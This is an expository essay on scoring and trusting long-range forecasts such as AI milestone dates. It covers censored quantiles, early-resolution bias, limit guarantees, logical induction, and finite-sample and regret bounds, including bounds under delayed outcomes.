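A quantile of a date forecast is the date by which the forecast gives the event a certain probability of having happened. The median is the 50% quantile. If a quantile falls before the cutoff, an evaluator can read it from the part of the forecast before the cutoff. If it falls after, the evaluator can record it only as "later than the cutoff", and can record an outcome after the cutoff the same way. Taggart and colleagues prove that a standard scoring rule for quantiles still works when quantiles and outcomes are recorded like this.

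The mean of a date forecast depends on how its probability is spread after the cutoff. Taggart and colleagues prove that this rules out a sound score for the mean by constructing two forecasts that are identical before the cutoff but have different means. For example, suppose the cutoff is ten years, and one forecast spreads its probability evenly over the next 15 years, so its mean is 7.5 years. The other forecast is the same for the first ten years but puts more of the remaining third of its probability soon after year 10, which lowers its mean to about 7.2 years. Because the two forecasts agree on everything that could happen by year 10, any answer scored at that point has the same expected score under both. The score therefore cannot make 7.5 the best answer under the first forecast and 7.2 the best under the second, even though both means fall before the cutoff.

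A milder problem is that all quantiles after the cutoff get the same score. In 2030, a median of 2035 would score the same as a median of 2080. In the simulation with the 6-month cutoff, Lucy's and Muli's 90th-percentile dates were both beyond the cutoff for about 97% of products. Even with 10,000 products, the difference between them wasn't significant, although Taggart and colleagues found a significant difference when they repeated the experiment with 500,000. Lucy's and Muli's 10th-percentile dates often differed before the cutoff. So people who forecast AI milestones decades away should probably state the date by which they see a 10% chance as well as the median, since the earlier date can be tested sooner.

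### The questions that resolve first

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 50% chance of happening within ten years, and all of these probabilities are correct. If the yearly chance is constant, about 13 of the events will happen in the first two years. Those 13 questions resolve "yes", and the other 87 stay open because they can't resolve "no" until the ten years are up.

After two years, every resolved question to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance will have resolved "yes". The same will be true of the 29 questions resolved by year five and the 46 resolved by year nine. About 50 questions will then resolve "no" at the deadline.

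Scoring the early results also rewards exaggeration. If a rival had given every event a 90% chance, the rival's Brier score on the 13 resolved questions would be 0.01, which is better than the honest forecaster's 0.25.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. At every evaluation date before the end, these perfect forecasts looked too low when scored on the resolved questions. Lehmann also examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, of which only 35 had deadlines after the data were collected, including one about whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of "yes" answers, at a given forecast probability, by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this bias in its public track record.

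The bias can go the other way when an event can be ruled out early but not confirmed early. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Anyone told in 2025 that the question had resolved could deduce the answer was "no", because she wouldn't have turned 100 until 2026. This is a problem for tests of AI forecasters that use old questions, since a model could use the date of the test to make the same deduction. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one such test had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another.

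The same bias applies to AI milestones that arrive early. We can't conclude from them that forecasts of AI progress are too slow without also counting the milestones that forecasters expected by now but that haven't arrived.

### Scoring the open questions too

The simplest remedy is to drop every question whose deadline is still in the future, even if it has already resolved. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by the evaluation date. This works well for short-range questions, but it would exclude all 100 ten-year questions until the ten years were up.

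It is better to choose a date and score every question on whether the event had happened by then. At the two-year mark, the honest forecaster's 50% within ten years becomes 13% within two, which matches the 13 events out of 100. The rival's 90% becomes 37%. Scoring the open questions as well reverses the ranking:

| Average Brier score after two years | Honest forecaster (50%) | Rival (90%) |
|---|---|---|
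| Only the 13 resolved questions | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| All 100 questions | 0.11 | 0.17 |

To score forecasts at the two-year mark, the evaluator needs each forecaster's probability for that date. If a forecaster gave only a ten-year figure, the evaluator has to assume how the risk is spread over the ten years. Lehmann discusses the US Geological Survey's 2008 earthquake forecasts for California, which gave only the total chance over 30 years. One area with less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 had one of magnitude 7.1 in 2019. If the yearly risk was constant, the forecast implied a chance of less than 4% by then. Lehmann would prefer forecasters to give a probability for each year, so that anyone could work out the chance up to any date.

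Forecasting questions often open at different times, so some have run longer than others. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, faced this problem when predicting when customers would cancel a music subscription. Suppose an evaluator wants to score predictions for the first year, but some customers joined only six months ago. If the evaluator keeps the recent customers who have already cancelled and drops the rest, the best-scoring forecast for recent customers is a 100% chance of cancelling. Kvamme and Borgan therefore leave out all customers who joined less than a year ago, whether or not they have cancelled. Similarly, a score at the three-year mark should include only questions that opened at least three years ago.

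An older analysis of AI forecasts shows how much difference the open questions can make. Charles Dillon, in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, looked at 41 questions that asked for the date of some AI development. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters had expected, which made it look as if AI was progressing faster than the forecasts. Dillon suspected a selection effect, and checked how likely forecasters had thought each of the 41 events was to have happened by then:

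| Forecast chance of having happened | Questions | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

Forecasters had expected at least 5.75 of the 11 events in the bottom three rows to have happened, but only four had. If anything, they had expected AI to progress faster than it did. This evidence is weak because one of the unresolved questions in the last row arguably should have resolved "yes" already, and the first row groups forecasts of 1% with forecasts of 24%. The 41 questions are also related, because a general speed-up in AI would bring many of the events forward.

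## What does convergence in the limit promise about today's estimate?

An evaluator who can't yet score most of a date forecast might look for reassurance in the method behind it. Some methods come with a proof that their estimates will converge to the truth as evidence accumulates. This is a limit guarantee, and it is compatible with any error at all in today's estimate. In full, it reads:

for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a time N such that, for every n > N, |estimate after n observations − truth| < ε

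Convergence in the limit guarantees that for any chosen tolerance, say one percentage point, there is some number of observations N after which the estimate's error stays within that tolerance. N can depend on the tolerance and on how the observations turn out, and the guarantee doesn't have to include its value. A finite-time guarantee would bound the error after a stated number of observations.

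Suppose an estimator gives 90% for its first 10^100 observations, whatever they are, and after that gives the frequency observed so far. If that frequency converges to 10%, so does the estimator, because a limit doesn't depend on any finite number of early values. But one observation every second since the Big Bang would total only about 4 × 10^17, so the estimator would still be giving 90%.

### The straight rule and its rivals

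The philosopher Hans Reichenbach used a limit guarantee to defend induction. His defense relies on the straight rule, which estimates the long-run frequency of an event by its frequency so far, so two occurrences in 20 trials give an estimate of 10%. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Reichenbach conceded to David Hume that we can't prove the future will resemble the past. But the straight rule's estimates will converge to the frequency's limit if it has one, and no rule can do better if it doesn't. Reichenbach compared this to a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could.

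The trouble is that other rules will also find the limit. We could add any correction to the observed frequency, as long as the correction eventually shrinks to nothing. One such rule pretends to have seen 1,000 earlier trials, 900 of them successes. This is how it compares with the straight rule and the stubborn estimator if a tenth of the real trials succeed:

| Real trials | Straight rule | With 1,000 imaginary trials | Stubborn estimator |
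|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 88% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 10.8% | 90% |

Reichenbach knew about these rival rules and preferred the straight rule because it was simpler. Wesley Salmon objected that simplicity wasn't enough of a reason, since the rules give different estimates today. For any finite set of observations and any number between 0% and 100%, some convergent rule gives that number as its estimate.

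Salmon tried to exclude rivals to the straight rule by adding requirements. For example, the estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes should add up to 100%, and they shouldn't depend on the language used to describe the outcomes. Ian Hacking showed in 1968 that these requirements weren't enough to single out the straight rule. Unlike convergence, though, the requirements do apply to today's estimate.

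The straight rule isn't obviously the best choice for small samples. After a single trial it gives either 0% or 100%, which risks an infinite log penalty on the next trial. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts avoids this, and the resulting rule also converges.

### When forecasters must come to agree

Another limit guarantee concerns agreement between forecasters. Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, see the same evidence and update their probabilities on it in the standard Bayesian way. In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if Ann gives a positive probability to every event that Ben does, then Ben should be certain that Ann's forecasts will approach his own. This holds for forecasts of the whole future, with the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinking to zero.

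Suppose Ben is sure that some AI milestone will never arrive. Ann thinks there is a 50% chance that it never will, and otherwise expects a constant yearly chance of arrival, with a median wait of 40 years. Ann gives a positive probability to the only future Ben considers possible, so the condition holds. If the milestone doesn't arrive, Ann's probability that it ever will slowly approaches Ben's figure of zero, falling from 50% to 46% after ten years, 33% after 40 years and 15% after a century.

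The condition fails in the other direction, because Ann gives the milestone's arrival a positive probability and Ben gives it zero. The theorem therefore gives Ann no reason to expect that Ben will come to agree with her. It also doesn't show that Ben is right, because his certainty that Ann will end up agreeing with him comes from his own certainty that the milestone won't arrive.

The condition is also stricter than it may look. Suppose Ben is sure a coin lands heads exactly 30% of the time, and Ann thinks every bias from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Ann's forecast for the next toss will approach 30% if Ben is right. But because Ann spread her probability over a continuous range, she gave zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 30%, which Ben considers certain. No number of tosses will change that, so their forecasts of the whole future never merge.

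If Ben's probabilities are the true ones, merging means that Ann's forecasts approach the truth. This is probably the most useful way to read the theorem, but nobody can check its condition without knowing the true probabilities. An evaluator can only check whether a forecaster has ruled out something that looks possible.

### Expecting to be calibrated

Philip Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) concerns a forecaster who gives a probability each day, learns the outcome, and updates coherently before giving the next one. A rule can select days using only information available before their outcomes, for example by taking every day on which the forecast was close to 30%. If any such rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must be certain that the average forecast on those days and the frequency of the event will converge to each other.

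This is because, in the forecaster's opinion, the gap between each outcome and its forecast has an expected value of zero, whatever happened on earlier days. The gaps are like a gambler's winnings in a series of fair bets with limited stakes. The gambler could gain or lose a lot in total, but the average gain per bet goes to zero with probability one.

This probability is also the forecaster's own. A forecaster might be convinced that every day has a 90% chance of rain, independently of all other days. These beliefs are coherent, so the theorem applies. Even if it rains on only 100 of the first 1,000 days, the forecaster has to treat the record as an extraordinary coincidence and remain certain of being well calibrated in the end. Dawid found it troubling that a coherent forecaster can't take seriously the possibility of being badly calibrated in the long run.

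The theorem can't help anyone choose between two coherent forecasters who disagree. If one expects full automation in 2030 and the other expects it in 2040, both would still be certain of their own long-run calibration.

The convergence result also assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Someone who makes 1,000 forecasts about the state of the world in 2040 has to make them all before learning any of the outcomes. If the forecasts all depend on how fast AI progresses, they could all be wrong in the same direction.

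In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Gordon Belot argued that theorems of this kind count against the Bayesian account of rationality. His target was the related result that Bayesians must be certain their beliefs will converge to the truth, even though it is easy to construct sequences of evidence for which those beliefs don't converge to it.

Suppose a forecaster is considering the hypothesis that, from some day on, it will never rain again. We could construct a sequence with dry days until the forecaster's probability for this rises above two thirds, then wet days until it falls below one third, and so on. The hypothesis is false because the rain always comes back, but the forecaster's probability rises and falls forever. This works against any forecaster open-minded enough to be swayed by long runs of weather. Belot showed that, in a standard topological sense, almost all sequences defeat such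 a forecaster, yet the forecaster must give them a total probability of zero.

One reply is that "almost all" in the topological sense has little to do with what is likely. Adam Elga's *Bayesian Humility* (2016) replies instead that the convergence theorems assume countable additivity, the rule that the probability of one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurring equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Bayesians who drop this assumption can doubt that they will converge. But they then lose the limit guarantee, so Elga's reply doesn't help anyone who wanted to rely on that guarantee.

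### Prices on unproved mathematics

The theorems so far concern a reasoner who knows all the logical consequences of their beliefs, which real forecasters don't. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) gives the example of a large number N that might be prime. Before anyone tests N for divisors, a reasonable probability that it is prime is about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a 100-digit number. Whether N is prime is already fixed, and a person could find out by calculation alone.

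Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. The axioms of arithmetic imply every theorem, so anyone who is certain of the axioms must be certain of every theorem, including the ones nobody has found yet.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a standard that a reasoner with limited computing power can meet. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market:

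1. A deductive process lists the mathematical sentences proved so far. In their main example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.
2. Each day the reasoner puts a price between $0 and $1 on every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%.
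3. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day. The time it takes to do so on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, and its orders must vary continuously with the prices.
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. To work these out, we value its shares on each day in every way that is consistent with what the deductive process has proved by then.

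The logical induction criterion is that no such trader exploits the market. Any sequence of prices that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked about $5 by then. After that it makes a sure profit of 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market. If the price had instead risen to $1 after a million days, the trader would have made about half a million dollars, and the criterion would allow it. Yuan describes the criterion as a weak "no Dutch book" condition. A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money, and the criterion rules out only unlimited losses to traders that are easy enough to compute.

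Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm goes through a list of all the permitted traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into one large trader, with less weight on those further down the list. Each day the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because the orders vary continuously with the prices. For example, a trader that would buy at 40 cents and sell at 60 would do neither at some price in between. The combined trader would exploit the market if any trader on the list did, but its gains over all time come to less than $1, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

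### What a logical inductor eventually learns

The first consequence is that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising back above 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high price. The trader would make at least 20 cents each time and never have more than one share at risk.

The limiting prices are also coherent. Sentences the axioms prove end up at $1, those they disprove end up at $0, and the prices of the rest satisfy the laws of probability. This alone isn't difficult to achieve. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner could give every sentence a probability of zero until its proof turns up, and then switch to one. That reasoner would be right about every theorem in the limit, but it would be wrong about each one until the proof appeared.

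"Logical Induction" therefore puts more emphasis on learning patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. Running it on the number n would settle the claim that its output for n is 0, 1 or 2, but might take far more than n days. A logical inductor will still learn to give that claim a probability close to 100% by day n. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying shares in such claims at low prices and profit when the claims were settled. A logical inductor will also learn to give about 10% to the claim that some very distant digit of π is a 7, assuming there is no quick way to predict the digits.

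Garrabrant and colleagues say that the inductor learns such patterns "in a timely manner". They define this with the same quantifiers as before, so for every tolerance there is an N such that, for all n > N, the price of the nth sentence on day n is within that tolerance of the right value. They note that N can be arbitrarily large and that convergence could take a very long time. The inductor prices the later sentences in the sequence accurately before they are proved, but it could first be wrong about any finite number of sentences.

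Calibration, too, holds only in the limit. Suppose the axioms can settle every sentence in a sequence, and a logical inductor gives infinitely many of them prices near 80%. If the frequency of truth among those sentences converges, it converges to about 80%. But it doesn't have to converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence in which the first sentence depends on one unpredictable digit of π, the next 10 all depend on another, the next 100 on a third, and so on. The right probability for each later sentence is 50%. But at the end of each group, about 90% of all the sentences so far belong to that group and are either all true or all false, so a reasoner who gives the right probability every time will repeatedly look badly calibrated.

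### Why the criterion fixes no price today

We might hope to calculate how long a logical inductor takes to become accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no general method for this can exist. Suppose a program could take any theorem and any tolerance, and give a deadline after which the theorem's price stays within that tolerance of $1. We could then use it to find out whether an arbitrary sentence is provable, by running two searches at once:

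- Look for a proof of the sentence.
- Look for a tolerance, and a day after the corresponding deadline, at which the price is still too low.

If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds for a small enough tolerance. Together, the two searches would tell us whether the sentence is provable. But logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can decide this for every sentence of arithmetic, so no program can supply the deadlines.

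"Logical Induction" describes a computable algorithm, but the algorithm's running time and actual prices depend on arbitrary choices, such as the order in which it lists the traders. The paper calls the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on any finite number of days. They give the example of setting every price to zero on the 23rd day. We could also replace the prices for the first million days with random numbers. A trader might make a large profit in that time, but it would be finite. The criterion therefore doesn't fix the price of any sentence on any given day, including today.

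### The price of the Riemann hypothesis

Garrabrant and colleagues began their paper with the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a conjecture that mathematicians had a lot of evidence for but couldn't prove. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate, as MoveTheNeedle.news explains in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

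On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found by working with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had confirmed every step.

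The logical induction criterion didn't require any particular price for the hypothesis in 2016 or in the ten years that followed, so 1% and 99% were both allowed. It doesn't require a high price even now. Once a proof enters the deductive process, a trader can safely buy any share that costs less than $1, so the price can't stay low forever, but it could stay at 1% for another million days.

If a logical inductor's axioms prove the hypothesis, the price it assigns to the hypothesis must converge to $1. Lean's usual foundations are stronger than Peano arithmetic, so a proof in Lean doesn't by itself show that Peano arithmetic can prove the hypothesis. If Peano arithmetic can't, the price assigned by a logical inductor based on it would converge to a value strictly between $0 and $1, even though the hypothesis is true.

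Mathematicians can restate the Riemann hypothesis as a claim about every whole number, which a computer can test one number at a time. A logical inductor would eventually learn to expect each new case to hold, but it might never become certain of the general claim. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not become certain of a general claim by seeing more cases, and that no method could always do so while keeping some of the algorithm's other properties.

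Suppose two people had assigned the hypothesis a probability in 2016, one 90% and the other 60%. A logical inductor could have produced either number. After the proof, the first person's log penalty is 0.11 and the second's is 0.51, and the odds shift towards the first by a factor of 1.5. Before the proof, knowing that both people used convergent methods wouldn't have shifted the odds.

### Should an asymptotic result reassure anyone?

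In a debate on what is now the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a critic posting as IAFF User 240 complained that the logical induction criterion throws away "any rate information". The criterion covers whether a trader can make an infinite profit, but not how quickly the inductor will correct the mistake that the trader is exploiting.

The critic compared two ways of finding where a curve crosses zero. Newton's method uses the curve's slope to improve each guess, and under suitable conditions it gets close within a few steps. The other method tries every fraction in an arbitrary order and keeps the best so far. Both methods converge, but only Newton's method is useful, so convergence alone can't be what makes it useful.

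The critic also imagined changing the algorithm so that it stopped adding new traders after some astronomically large number. This would destroy the guarantee without changing any price that anyone would live to see. The result about finite changes was the reverse, that we can ruin every price we will ever see without affecting the guarantee.

Defenders replied that much of theoretical computer science consists of asymptotic results, and that these often come before practical methods. In their view, the paper was meant to show that a computable reasoner could have all these properties at once, which wasn't obvious beforehand. Another critic answered that an asymptotic result is encouraging when similar results usually lead to good finite ones. Here, a proof shows that no computable deadline exists, so there is less reason for optimism.

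The defenders' best argument is that no method could be expected to notice every pattern by a single deadline. If two theories make the same predictions for a thousand years, nobody can tell before then which is right. A trader could also have a hard mathematical fact built into it and profit from that fact before any reasoner could work it out. People, too, take longer to notice complicated patterns.

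This explains why the guarantee is weak, but it doesn't help anyone who has to act on a price today. The defenders also pointed out that the construction limits how much each trader can ever win, which bounds the total error. Under the paper's weights, the tenth trader on the list, with a loss limit of $1, can never gain more than about $6,100, while the cap for the hundredth is about $8 × 10^30. Even the smaller cap doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen, so they could all be happening now.

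### What limit guarantees can rule out

Limit guarantees are useful for ruling out methods that would never learn, however much evidence they had. They rule out a forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain every day regardless of the record, and a Bayesian who gives zero probability to something that turns out to be true, since no later evidence can raise that probability. If a forecasting model gives a milestone no chance of arriving before 2035, it is worth asking whether its builders think an earlier arrival is impossible or just left it out.

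However, a method that never converges can be better in practice than one that does. Suppose the true frequency is 10% and a rule uses only the last 20 observations. Its typical error will stay at about 7 percentage points, but it will still do better than the rule with 1,000 imaginary trials for roughly the first 11,000 observations. If the true frequency changes over time, ignoring old observations may help. AI forecasters will see far fewer than 11,000 milestones, and the pace of progress is unlikely to stay constant.

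An evaluator also can't apply the test to a track record alone, because any finite list of forecasts, good or bad, could be the beginning of a method that converges or of one that doesn't. The evaluator needs to know how the forecaster would respond to evidence that hasn't arrived yet. They can work this out for a published model or algorithm, but someone who forecasts by judgement usually can't provide a complete rule to check.

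## What can be guaranteed after finitely many forecasts?

The law of large numbers guarantees that the frequency of an event in independent trials converges to its probability, but it doesn't say how close the two are after any particular number of trials. In 1963, the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality that does. If n independent events each have probability p, then for any tolerance ε

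P(|frequency − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To get within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, set ε = 0.05 and find the n that brings the right-hand side down to 0.05. The answer is ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 740 cases. Halving the error takes four times as many:

| Independent cases | Largest error, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 30 points |
| 100 | 14 points |
| 740 | 5 points |
| 3,000 | 2.5 points |
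| 18,500 | 1 point |

Suppose a forecaster said "30%" 740 times and 40% of the events happened. If 30% had been the correct probability each time, the chance of a gap that large would have been less than one in a million.

The inequality holds for every value of p and every sample size n. The usual large-sample approximation requires only about 385 cases instead of 740, but it can be inaccurate for small samples or rare events.

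Hoeffding's inequality requires the cases to be independent. If the 740 questions came in 74 groups of ten, and all ten in a group always resolved the same way, the evaluator would effectively have 74 cases and an error of up to 16 points. The evaluator also has to choose the number of cases in advance, since someone who keeps checking the frequency can stop when it happens to look good or bad.

The inequality also applies when the events have different probabilities, in which case it bounds the gap between the frequency and the average probability. A more general version doesn't require the events to be independent, as long as the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. If every forecast is the right probability given everything that has happened so far, then after 740 forecasts there is at least a 95% chance that the average forecast is within 5 percentage points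 of the frequency. This result is a finite-time counterpart of Dawid's calibration theorem.

Both versions bound an average over past cases, but not the error of forecast number 741, which might concern a different kind of event.

### Doing nearly as well as the best of a group

We can drop all assumptions about the events if we only want to compare a forecaster with other forecasters. Regret is how much worse a forecaster's total score is than that of the best member of some comparison group, where we pick the best member after seeing all the outcomes. Under the log penalty, there is a simple way to keep regret small by mixing the group's forecasts:

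1. Give each of the N forecasters a weight of 1/N.
2. Forecast the weighted average of their probabilities.
3. When the outcome arrives, multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to it. Then rescale the weights to add up to one, and go back to step 2.

This follows from Bayes' rule for someone who thinks that exactly one of the N forecasters has the right probabilities, and has no idea which.

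To bound the mixture's regret, multiply together the probabilities that a forecaster gave to each outcome. The forecaster's total log penalty is minus the logarithm of this product. Before each round, the forecasters' weights are in proportion to their products so far, and it follows that the mixture's own product is always the average of the N products:

mixture's product = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N)/N

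None of the products is negative, so this average is at least 1/N times the largest of them. Taking logarithms gives

mixture's total penalty ≤ best forecaster's total penalty + ln N

For 16 forecasters, the regret is at most ln 16, or about 2.77, regardless of the number of forecasts. This bound holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, even if an adversary chooses them.

For example, suppose 15 forecasters always say 50%, the sixteenth always says 90%, and the event happens every time. The mixture starts at 52.5%, but after ten rounds it has 96% of its weight on the sixteenth forecaster and forecasts 88%. Its total penalty over those ten rounds is 3.78, compared with 1.05 for the sixteenth forecaster and 6.93 for each of the others.

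The ln N bound only limits how much worse the mixture does than the best forecaster in the group. If all 16 forecasters gave a 1% chance to events that happened every time, each would have a penalty of 276 after 60 rounds, and so would the mixture. The mixture's regret would be zero, even though someone who always said 50% would have a penalty of only 42. A small regret is therefore evidence of good forecasts only if we have some other reason to think that the group contains a good forecaster.

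The comparison group can be infinite. The rule that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts is equivalent to a mixture of forecasters who each stick to one probability, with every probability from 0% to 100% represented. After n rounds, its regret against the best of them is at most ln(n + 1), which is 4.1 after 60 rounds. Its regret equals this bound if every outcome is the same. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) uses ravens as an example. The rule gives a probability of 1/1,001 to seeing 1,000 black ravens in a row, so its total penalty is ln 1,001, or 6.9. A forecaster certain that all ravens are black would have a penalty of zero.

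Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2001), in *Worst-Case Bounds for the Logarithmic Loss of Predictors*, note that regret under the log penalty is closely related to the inefficiency of a data-compression method. A compression program gives short codes to likely files, so a program that mixes 16 ways of guessing what comes next needs at most four more bits to encode a file than the best of them. Similar bounds exist for other scores. For example, a slightly different way of combining 16 forecasts keeps the regret in total Brier score below 1.39, half the bound for the log penalty in natural-log units.

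### Bounds on the total error

If one of the 16 forecasters gives the true probabilities, the bound on regret also bounds the mixture's error. The expected regret in each round is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probability and the mixture's forecast, which is at least twice the squared gap between them. The expected regrets add up to at most ln 16, so the expected squared gaps add up to at most half that, 1.39.

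This bound on total error implies that, on average, the mixture will be off by 10 points or more in at most 139 rounds, and by 20 points or more in at most 35, even if it forecasts forever. That is much more informative than a guarantee that holds only in the limit, but it doesn't identify which rounds these are.

A mixture of two forecasters can have a perfect record for 50 years and then incur all its regret in year 51. In each of the first 50 years, both forecasters correctly give some event a 0% chance of happening that year. In year 51, one still says 0%, but the other says 100% and is right. The mixture started with equal weights on the two forecasters, and their identical forecasts have left those weights unchanged, so it forecasts 50% and incurs a regret of ln 2. An evaluator could not have predicted this error from the mixture's record at year 50.

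Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, applies the same idea to all computable ways of assigning probabilities to a sequence, mixing them with more weight on the simpler ones. A forecaster whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight of about 2^(−K). By the same argument as before, but with unequal weights, the regret against a forecaster of weight w is at most ln(1/w), which is about K ln 2 here.

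If a K-bit program can compute the true probabilities, the expected squared errors of Solomonoff's forecasts for a yes/no sequence therefore add up to at most (K ln 2)/2. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* states the result in this form. If K were 100, the total would be at most 35, so on average no more than about 3,500 forecasts could be off by 10 percentage points.

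Nobody can use this result to calculate a number for a real forecast, because no program can compute K in general or Solomonoff's forecasts exactly. A program for the true probabilities would give an upper limit on K, but anyone who could write that program could use it to forecast instead.

Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, add that the group is too broad to allow any useful statement about accuracy at a particular time. They contrast this with independent data from a fixed distribution, where the error after n observations is typically proportional to 1/√n, as in Hoeffding's inequality. Logical inductors have a similar weakness.

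People usually care about how much error is still to come. Chernov and colleagues bound this by replacing K with the length of the shortest program for the true probabilities *given the observations so far*, plus a small term for the number of observations. Suppose a sequence repeats the same random-looking 512 × 512 colour image over and over. The original bound allows millions of errors, because describing the image takes about 6.3 million bits. But once the forecaster has seen the image, describing the rest of the sequence takes hardly any extra information, so the new bound allows only a few more errors, as common sense suggests. The new quantity is also uncomputable.

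A total-error bound is least reassuring for a milestone that can arrive only once. The yearly outcomes are "no" for a long time and then "yes" once, and the forecast for that last year, the one that matters, can be badly wrong without violating the bound. For example, a forecaster who gave 1% to the year of arrival would have a log penalty of 4.6 for that year, well within the total of 69 that the bound allows for a 100-bit program.

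### When outcomes arrive late

The mixture needs each outcome before it makes the next forecast, because it uses the outcomes to set each forecaster's weight. But long-range forecasters have to make many forecasts before the first outcome is known.

In *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002) studied forecasts whose outcomes arrive a fixed d rounds late. A forecaster can run d + 1 copies of the same method in rotation. By the time a copy is used again, the outcome of its previous forecast is known, so no copy faces a delay. Each copy has a regret of at most ln N, so their total regret is at most (d + 1) ln N.

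Suppose someone forecasts at the start of every year, from 2027 on, whether some event will happen in the year that begins 30 years later. The first outcome is known at the end of 2057, after 30 more forecasts, so d = 30 and the method needs 31 copies. One copy forecasts in 2027 and 2058, another in 2028 and 2059, and so on. With 16 forecasters to choose from, the total regret is at most 31 × 2.77, or about 86.

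This guarantee is useless over any realistic period. It allows a total log penalty up to 86 higher than that of the best of 16 forecasters. Someone who ignores all of them and says 50% every year for 60 years has a total penalty of 60 × 0.69, or about 42, whatever happens.

The number of forecasts it takes before the guarantee is worth anything grows in proportion to the number of copies:

| Rounds of delay | Copies | Bound on regret, 16 forecasters | Forecasts before always saying 50% costs as much |
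|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 16.6 | 24 |
| 10 | 11 | 30.5 | 44 |
| 30 | 31 | 86.0 | 124 |

With a 30-year delay, it would take more than 124 yearly forecasts for the bound to guarantee a better score than always forecasting 50%, even if one of the 16 forecasters were perfect. Switching to the Brier score doesn't help, because the bound on regret would be 43, while always forecasting 50% for 60 years would give a total loss of only 15.

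The bound of 86 can actually be reached. Suppose 15 of the 16 forecasters are certain each year that the event won't happen, one is certain that it will, and it happens every year. The mixture's first forecast is 1/16. Without a delay, it would have a penalty of 2.77 in the first year and then follow the right forecaster. With a 30-year delay, it makes the same forecast 31 times before the first outcome arrives, for a total penalty of 86.

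No method can avoid this kind of problem in general. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, explain why by imagining outcomes that change only once every d + 1 rounds. The forecaster gets no useful information within such a block, so it incurs the loss from a single surprise d + 1 times. Weinberger and Ordentlich proved that rotating copies gives the smallest possible worst-case regret, including under the log penalty. However, each copy ignores what the others have learned, so a method that shared this information might well do better on ordinary sequences.

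Delay weakens some other guarantees less. Many methods have a regret bound proportional to √n after n rounds. Splitting the rounds among d + 1 copies of the method multiplies such a bound by √(d + 1). For a 30-year delay, that factor is 5.6 instead of 31.

Joulani and colleagues also generalized the method to irregular delays. Their algorithm starts a new copy only when all the existing ones are waiting for outcomes, so it needs as many copies as the largest number of questions open at once. A forecaster who answered one ten-year question per decade would need only one copy, but would make only six forecasts in 60 years.

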